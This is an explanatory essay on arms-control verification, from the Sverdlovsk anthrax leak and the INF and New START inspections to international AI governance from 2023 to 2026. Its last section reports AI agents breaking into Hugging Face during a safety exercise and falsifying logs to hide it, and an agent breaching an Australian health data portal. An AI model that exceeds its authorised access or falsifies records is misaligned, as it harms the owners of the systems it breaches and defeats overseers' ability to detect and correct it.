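In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to make that case. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues found the meat explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

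Meselson's team reached the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team relied on a government list of the dead, gravestones, interviews with families and notes from 42 autopsies. The victims had inhaled the spores, as Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, reported from the work of Russian pathologists. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then worked out where and when this had happened:

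1. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, which ran south from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Three more lived in it.
2. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training at an army base inside the strip. Their classes began on Monday 2 April.
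3. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from the local airport showed that between the start of the classes and that first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.
4. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. They estimated that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

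The study established where the outbreak came from, but not what work was being done at Compound 19. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which would also require keeping anthrax. So even an exact reconstruction of the leak, 15 years later, could not by itself prove that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Some Russian officials still blame the meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

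### Defectors, an admission and a rejected protocol

The best evidence of the wider programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments confronted Soviet leaders in private and, in January 1991, sent experts to four Biopreparat sites, where their Soviet hosts denied doing anything illegal.

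The denials ended after the Soviet Union broke up. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. That year Russia acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued long after 1972, and it agreed with the United States and Britain on reciprocal visits. The visits petered out within a few years, and foreign experts never got into the main military laboratories. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail.

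The convention took effect more than 14 years before Pasechnik defected, so the Soviet Union had little reason to fear that its rivals would catch it in time to respond.

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol on compliance. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories, accept occasional visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. Supporters thought that declarations and visits would at least make cheating harder. A few weeks later the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada to see how easily someone else could do so. The US government called this defensive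 research. Inspectors who found the same plant in Russia would have had trouble telling whether it was legal.

In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider measures on compliance and verification, among other things, and gave it until the end of 2025. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a result, and by August 2025 it had not agreed on any measures. The following month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. At the end of 2025 the convention still had no inspectors.

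### What the missile treaty removed

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from December 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, and formal talks resumed only in March 1985.

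Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and gave the two countries three years to destroy the ones they had. They finished in May 1991, a few weeks early, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

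| Soviet missiles | Destroyed | American missiles | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | 718 | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| SS-20 | 654 | Pershing II | 234 |
| SS-23 | 239 | Pershing IA | 169 |
| SS-4 | 149 | | |
| SSC-X-4 | 80 | | |
| SS-5 | 6 | | |
| Total | 1,846 | Total | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States because it had more of them and the treaty required both countries to end with none. Both could keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, which they removed before destroying the missiles. This made the disarmament less complete, but it meant that neither side had to show the other how its warheads worked.

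### How the inspections worked

The two governments used five methods, each of which covered a gap left by the others.

1. Data exchange. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment, with their dimensions, photographs and exact locations. When the treaty took effect in June 1988, the American list had 2,332 items and the Soviet list 5,439, according to Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. They updated the lists every six months. They also gave 30 days' notice before destroying missiles, or 10 days' notice if they were going to destroy them by launching them.
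2. Baseline visits. In July and August 1988, teams of up to 10 inspectors checked the lists against what they found. The Soviet Union had 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the United States had 31, some at home and some in western Europe. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, but had no right to open smaller ones.
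3. Short-notice visits. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site they wanted to see, and their escorts had nine hours to get them there.
4. Permanent monitoring. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside a former Pershing plant at Magna, Utah. They checked vehicles leaving the factories around the clock. Votkinsk mattered more, because it had assembled the SS-20 and still made a longer-range missile with a similar-looking stage.
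5. Witnessed destruction. Inspectors watched as the other side burned, crushed, cut up or blew up its missiles. Each country could also destroy up to 100 of them by launching them.

The treaty also made satellites more useful. The Soviet Union still had legal long-range missiles on trucks, and six times a year the United States could choose a base and ask to see the missiles there. Within six hours, the Soviets had to open the roofs of the missile shelters and move the missiles into the open, in view of satellites. This made it harder to hide SS-20s among them.

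By June 1994 each side had made 105 short-notice visits, the maximum the treaty allowed in six years. If the Soviet Union had kept banned missiles at one of its 130 listed sites, inspectors who chose 20 sites at random in a year would have had a 15 per cent chance of visiting the right one. If the missiles had been at five sites, the chance of visiting at least one would have been 57 per cent. The visits were therefore better at deterring a large violation than a small one.

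Inspections could not reveal missiles at unlisted sites. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had dozens of SS-23 missiles, which the Soviet Union had transferred to them before the treaty was signed and had not mentioned. The right to inspect expired in 2001, years before the dispute over a new Russian cruise missile that led to the treaty's end in August 2019 (dates from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

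### Why Moscow let inspectors in

The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than 30 years, and Khrushchev had called inspectors spies. The Soviet position changed within about a year. In September 1986 the Soviet Union and 34 other countries signed the Stockholm Document, which let small foreign teams observe large military exercises at short notice and gave the host country no right to refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987, so this was a low-risk trial. In October 1986 Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspection in principle when he met Reagan in Reykjavik, and by July 1987 his negotiators had agreed to exchange data, allow visits to missile sites and have the destruction of missiles witnessed.

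Many of Reagan's supporters credit Western pressure. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes, which gave Moscow a good reason to trade away its SS-20s. But the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by leaving the talks. Deployment continued under the next two Soviet leaders, and only the second, Gorbachev, who took office in March 1985, changed the policy on inspectors.

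The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that economic decline left Soviet leaders little choice but to end the rivalry with the West. This helps explain why Gorbachev wanted arms control in general, but it explains the INF Treaty less well, because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles and had to spend more to destroy them under inspection.

Another account starts with the war scare of November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously leaders in Moscow took this possibility. The effect on Reagan is better documented, because he wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many senior Soviet officials were afraid of the United States. The scare may have made him more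 willing to negotiate, but it came almost three years before the Soviet Union accepted inspectors.

Gorbachev's outlook fits the timing best. He argued that neither country could make itself safe by making the other afraid. General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspection centre, attributed its creation to "new political thinking", but this was Gorbachev's slogan and Medvedev was speaking to the army's newspaper. Better evidence comes from memoirs and the records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspectors might embarrass the army but would do little to help the United States in a war.

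These explanations are compatible. Pressure and economic strain gave Gorbachev reasons to want an agreement, and the United States would not sign one without inspections. His distrust of the military's excuses made that condition easier for him to accept.

### Why inspection can make an agreement impossible

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to arm less. Arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and two rivals that both arm may end up no stronger relative to each other, so they should often be able to agree to limits and share the savings. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect.

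In their model, one state may secretly try to build a new weapon while its rival watches. If both keep an agreement, they avoid the costs of an arms race. The rival can use up to the whole of this saving, S, to reward the first state for complying, and can withdraw the reward if it discovers cheating. Without the model's adjustment for delayed payoffs, the first state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

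where λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, G is the gain from having the weapon rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from being found out. Success counts as being found out, because a state with a new weapon will reveal it to get concessions.

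Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. If satellites would detect an unfinished effort 20 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 2.8, so the state cheats. To deter cheating, the rival needs a detection rate of at least 44 per cent. If satellites and spies can achieve that rate, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT. Otherwise the state has to open itself to inspection.

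But inspections can also reveal military secrets. A visit to a missile base can show how to attack it, and a visit to a factory can reveal the design of weapons that the agreement allows. The more the inspectors see, the more the rival might gain by using the information in a war or an arms race instead of keeping the agreement. This limits how much inspection a state can safely accept. If the limit in the example is 60 per cent detection, any arrangement between 44 and 60 per cent will work. If the limit is 30 per cent, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

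In the model, states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. They could use near-perfect inspection, and neither would be militarily worse off than it would be with no agreement.

### Evidence from warships, Iraq and the missile talks

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, and the French pointed out that no country could start building one in secret. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

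In Iraq after 1991, thorough inspections would have had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office protected him from assassination, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why he obstructed inspectors even after suspending the programmes. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

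The INF talks allow a closer comparison because the weapons and the two countries stayed the same. Between 1981 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The final treaty restricted inspectors to listed sites and one factory gate on each side. At Votkinsk, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without learning the details of the permitted one. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some missiles, but probably too few to be worth the risk.

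The theory's weak point is that it depends on how dangerous leaders think inspection is, and leaders who want an agreement have a reason to decide that inspection is safe. The Politburo may therefore have changed its mind because it wanted a treaty. The sensor and the shorter list of sites are stronger evidence, because they reduced what inspectors could learn regardless of what leaders in Moscow wanted. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes the related point that experts concentrate on how to monitor an agreement when they should first ask why adversaries negotiate at all.

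### Why biological weapons are harder to inspect

Coe and Vaynman do not apply their theory to the Biological Weapons Convention, but by their criteria biological weapons are among the hardest to limit. They say a capability needs more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian activity. An SS-20 was about 16 metres long, and each one came out of a known factory. Less than a gram of anthrax spores was enough to cause the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and a laboratory could grow more after inspectors left. Satellites help little, so inspectors would need access to many military and commercial laboratories.

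The inspectors would also see much more that a government has good reason to protect. Defence research shows which diseases a country cannot yet treat or detect, and a drug company's strains and methods may be very valuable to its competitors. When the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it was in effect claiming that the proposed inspections would expose sensitive information without revealing enough to catch a country that was cheating. If both claims were true, more visits would have made cheating detectable only by exposing even more sensitive information.

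The theory then seems to predict that there should have been no convention. But Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an outcome in which neither side arms, and by that definition the United States and the Soviet Union never had a deal on biological weapons. They did sign a convention, which the United States accepted because it had already given up its biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.

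The treaty was still useful. It gave the American and British governments a rule to hold Moscow to once Pasechnik had told them about the programme, and it gave Yeltsin a legal commitment to return to. But its usefulness depended on someone inside the programme deciding to leave.

An independent inspectorate could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret. That trust can fail, as in Iraq, where American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN teams that were supposed to look only for banned weapons.

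## Securing Soviet weapons after 1991, and the end of treaty limits by 2026

The Soviet Union destroyed its last medium-range missiles in May 1991 and broke up that December, leaving about 30,000 nuclear weapons in four countries. Over the next two decades, the United States paid to guard and dismantle many of them, and Americans worked at Russian weapons storage sites that no arms treaty had given them access to. But by February 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired.

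### Why Congress paid to disarm a former enemy

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials held Gorbachev captive for three days during a failed coup and cut him off from the nuclear command system. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, met him in Moscow soon afterwards and left unsure who had controlled the weapons. That autumn a proposal to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union failed because few members of Congress wanted to vote for foreign aid during a recession. Nunn and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar, then proposed a narrower plan to secure and destroy weapons, which the Senate passed by 86 votes to 8. The law let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its existing budget, about 0.14 per cent of the total.

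Nunn and Lugar argued that helping to secure Soviet weapons was in the United States' own interest. An unpaid officer might sell a warhead to someone the United States could not deter, and destroying a missile cost much less than defending against it. The security of nuclear material is close to a weakest-link good, because a thief needs only one badly guarded store. The United States therefore had the same kind of reason to pay for fences at Russian nuclear sites as for smallpox vaccination in Africa. Critics objected that the help would free Russian money for new weapons. It may have freed some, but the programme mostly supplied equipment and contractors for work that Russia could not afford and might have put off.

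The final totals, up to May 2013, are in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022).

| | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
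| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |

The programme also improved security at 24 warhead stores and found civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists. START I, a 1991 treaty, already required Moscow to make many of the removals. The warhead figure counts warheads that Russia took off missiles and bombers, but American inspectors did not watch Russia take them apart.

### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

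In 1991, an estimated 1,500 to 1,900 long-range warheads were in Ukraine, some 1,300 or 1,400 in Kazakhstan and about 80 in Belarus. The launch codes were in Moscow, so none of the three governments could readily have used these weapons. In May 1992, all three promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, American help with dismantling, and promises about its security. Russia, the United States and Britain put those promises in the Budapest Memorandum that December, which committed them to respect Ukraine's borders but not to defend them. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996, and the United States paid to destroy missiles and silos. In 1994 the United States also bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a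 poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee.

Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Other governments may conclude that they should not give up a weapon in exchange for a written assurance. However, Ukraine may not have been able to keep its arsenal, since it would have had to replace the Russian control systems, maintain the warheads and withstand pressure from Moscow and Washington.

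### Bomb uranium in American power stations

Under a separate agreement signed in February 1993, 500 tonnes of Russian bomb uranium became fuel for American reactors. That was enough uranium for 20,000 bombs, at 25 kilograms each.

Bomb uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most reactor fuel has less than 5 per cent. Russian plants diluted the bomb uranium to make reactor fuel. Mixing one tonne at 90 per cent with 29 tonnes at 1.5 per cent gives 30 tonnes at about 4.5 per cent. An American company bought the diluted uranium and sold it to power companies. American monitors visited the Russian plants to check that the uranium going in was weapons-grade, though they could not trace it to particular warheads.

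Dilution can be reversed, like the "denaturing" that American consultants proposed in 1946, and Russia had the enrichment plants to do it. But this fuel went to the United States, where reactors burned it. For much of the period it supplied about a tenth of American electricity. The purchases continued through two decades of changing governments, probably because they earned Russia billions of dollars and did not need a new vote in Congress every year. They ended on schedule in December 2013.

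### Why Russia let the Nunn-Lugar programme lapse

In October 2012 Russia refused to renew the agreement behind the programme, saying that the American proposal was "not consistent with our ideas" about how cooperation should work. Russian officials had never been comfortable with foreigners at military sites, and they disliked terms that protected American contractors from liability for accidents. Russia had accepted those terms in 1992, when it was in crisis and needed money, but by 2012 it could pay to dismantle its own weapons.

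A narrower agreement in June 2013 kept most of the work on nuclear security but ended joint dismantling of missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. After Russia annexed Crimea, the United States and Russia suspended most of the remaining work, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but they kept removing bomb-grade uranium from other countries, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

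### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). By the start of 2026 the total had fallen 83 per cent, to 12,187. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent treaties. Some of the cuts were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, and neither asked for inspections.

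The total number of warheads now falls only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling warheads they retired years ago. The number available for use reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has since risen to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

### The end of the ABM and INF treaties

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. The treaty forbade a nationwide missile defence, and President George W. Bush wanted one that could stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. Moscow had once warned that it would leave START I in response, but it stayed and negotiated a further reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

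The withdrawal did more harm than this suggested. The day after the withdrawal, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to American missile defences, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

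The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019 after five years of public accusations. The United States said that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence officials, Russia tested it at well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for ship-launched missiles, and then at shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres and displayed its launcher and container in January 2019. American officials did not attend because seeing the container would not show them the missile's range.

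Russia's main countercharge concerned an American missile-defence base in Romania, whose launchers resembled those that fire cruise missiles from warships. The United States replied that the Romanian launchers lacked the equipment to fire cruise missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States used a land-based launcher of the same family to fire a cruise missile more than 500 kilometres. The test showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, but it did not show that the base in Romania had broken the treaty.

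The American charge was stronger. NATO's members endorsed it in 2018, and in 2025 Ukrainian sources said Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. But the treaty's inspections had ended long before, so the two sides had no agreed way to settle the dispute. China also influenced the American decision. It had never joined the treaty, and most of its land-based missiles had ranges that the treaty prohibited for American ones.

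### How New START counted warheads

That left New START, which took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Unlike the SALT agreement of 1972, it limited the warheads themselves, and inspectors counted them:

1. Each country listed how many warheads each of its missiles carried.
2. Inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base at short notice and chose one missile.
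3. The hosts opened it, after covering the warheads to hide their design.
4. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the number with the list.

The covers addressed the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe by letting inspectors learn whether Russia was complying and little else. If Russia had secretly added warheads to one missile in ten, ten random checks a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles. Satellites alone would probably have found none.

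Each bomber counted as one warhead toward the total, although it could carry 16 or more, so 60 bombers added 60 instead of at least 960. Both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the planes to count.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. By 2020 the two sides had made 328 inspections in total and exchanged 19,852 notifications about the movement and status of their forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

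### What disappeared, and when

The treaty stopped working in stages.

| What New START provided | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Both sides paused them in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them |
| Data and notifications | Russia stopped in 2023, and the United States then withheld its own |
| Legal ceiling on warheads | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States tried to restart inspections, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended New START, citing American support for Ukraine, but said that Russia would keep to the numerical limits. American officials detected no large breach, but for three years running they reported that without inspections they could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. The treaty had therefore lost much of its practical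 value before it expired.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. President Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials wanted a new treaty that included China and also covered Russia's short-range weapons, which New START had left out. Six days after New START expired, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

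Informal restraint of this kind can last for a while. Until 1986, the two countries roughly observed SALT II, which the US Senate never approved. Governments can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries have room to add more to the missiles they already own. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could move faster if both countries began adding warheads. A government that cannot count the other side's warheads may add its own as a precaution. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that deployments by both countries will rise.

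### Three presidents in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, China, in the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has one short paragraph on nuclear weapons. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it sets no limits, timetable or monitoring. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions, and that Trump and Xi discussed AI that day.

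Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The declaration is therefore a poor predictor of what its signatories will do next.

China has long refused limits because its arsenal is much smaller, with about 620 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze at present numbers would make that gap legally binding. Trump said that China had asked him to cut 2,000 weapons first, which he called "a hard thing" to accept. The United States has about 3,700 weapons available for use, so after such a cut it would still have more than twice as many as China.

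There were small signs of movement. Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). He also proposed a channel for crisis communication among the three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Washington and Moscow also began with a hotline, in 1963, and agreed on missile limits nine years later. But even a dialogue may not last, since China dropped its most recent arms control talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

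### Why agreements for two countries did not last

Equality made the limits of 1972 and 2010 acceptable, but it is hard to define among three countries. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on as many as the United States. Both conditions can be met only if China has no warheads. The United States could drop its condition, since deterring two rivals does not necessarily take as many warheads as both of them have. Adding China to the talks may also mean adding Britain and France, because Russia wants their arsenals included. Together, Britain and France have about 595 warheads, nearly as many as China.

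New technology weakened the treaties because their limits were written for the weapons of the time. Some of Russia's new weapons, such as the nuclear-powered cruise missile, fell outside New START's categories. Missile defence did more damage by reviving the problem the ABM Treaty had addressed. Trump's planned Golden Dome shield is estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. In May 2026 Russia and China jointly called it a threat to strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). Even if the shield works poorly, Russian and Chinese planners may build more missiles in case it works well.

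American politics makes a treaty much easier to leave than to join. Approval takes two-thirds of the Senate, and Barack Obama won it for New START in 2010 only after promising large sums for modernising nuclear weapons. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without a vote in Congress. New START nearly expired in 2021, but Joe Biden, two weeks into his presidency, agreed to extend it two days before the deadline. In Russia, the decision to suspend New START was essentially Putin's, and he tied it to the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with whether the limits worked.

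The physical results of cooperation have lasted better than the treaty limits. Russia can put more warheads on its missiles, but it would have to build new submarines to replace the 33 that its shipyards cut up with American help, and it no longer has the 500 tonnes of uranium.

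## What governments have done about advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 no international agreement limited how capable an AI system could be or how much computing power a developer could use to train one. Governments had signed declarations at four summits and created a scientific panel at the United Nations, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of dangerous incidents. Nearly all of this counts as information sharing, the lowest level on the scale of coordination.

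Some of the warnings about AI came from the people building it. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics replied that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful a company's products are. Still, the signatories warned of a danger in their own industry even though they could lose money from strict rules. Before 2007, by contrast, most people who earned a living from American mortgages seem to have believed that housing was safe.

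Few governments could act on the warning. American companies make most of the leading models and Chinese companies make most of the rest, so the US and Chinese governments could do far more than all others combined.

### Who signed at the four summits

| Summit and text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
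| Seoul, May 2024, leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024, ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also commissioned a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models. Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the companies could withdraw at any time.

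The Seoul summit came closest to setting a limit on AI development, although the promise to observe it came from companies rather than governments. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. The companies also promised to publish their plans by the Paris summit nine months later, but several missed the deadline.

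At the Paris summit, the American and British governments refused to sign the declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-president JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. Both governments signed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later, as did China, but it mainly listed voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation there, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatures is a poor measure of coordination because governments can easily sign a text that requires nothing of them.

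### A panel without powers

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The panel and the dialogue cover only civilian uses of AI, and neither can tell a government what to do. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

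The panel could still be useful as a second opinion. The IMF was supposed to provide one on the American economy before 2008 but stayed close to the US government's view. The panel's scientists serve in a personal capacity, so they may find it easier to disagree with a powerful government. But they have no right to see unreleased models, so they will depend on what developers choose to disclose about the most advanced systems.

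The only binding agreement on AI is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, but lets them exempt national security activities. It does not limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

### Warning shots in 2026

In July 2026 governments received a warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe that shows a risk is real. Nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents used OpenAI models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting summarised by the US government broadcaster Voice of America. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a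 government health data portal.

The Australian case is more awkward for diplomats because a foreign company's software entered a state's own systems without any government ordering it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

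These incidents may explain why the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for reporting such events, but they do not explain why the two governments began to talk about AI. Reuters reported on 21 July that a dialogue was planned, according to Asia Times (2026). OpenAI had concluded only the day before that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

At home, the American government chose a voluntary agreement with technology companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

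The accord therefore sets common standards for companies in one country and involves no other government. The auditors are its most promising part, provided they can see unreleased systems and report problems to someone other than the company. Credit rating agencies were also outside judges, but before 2007 they gave their top grade to securities that later failed.

### Why neither government wanted to slow down

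On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with him. But Amodei also wrote that if democracies slowed down alone by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

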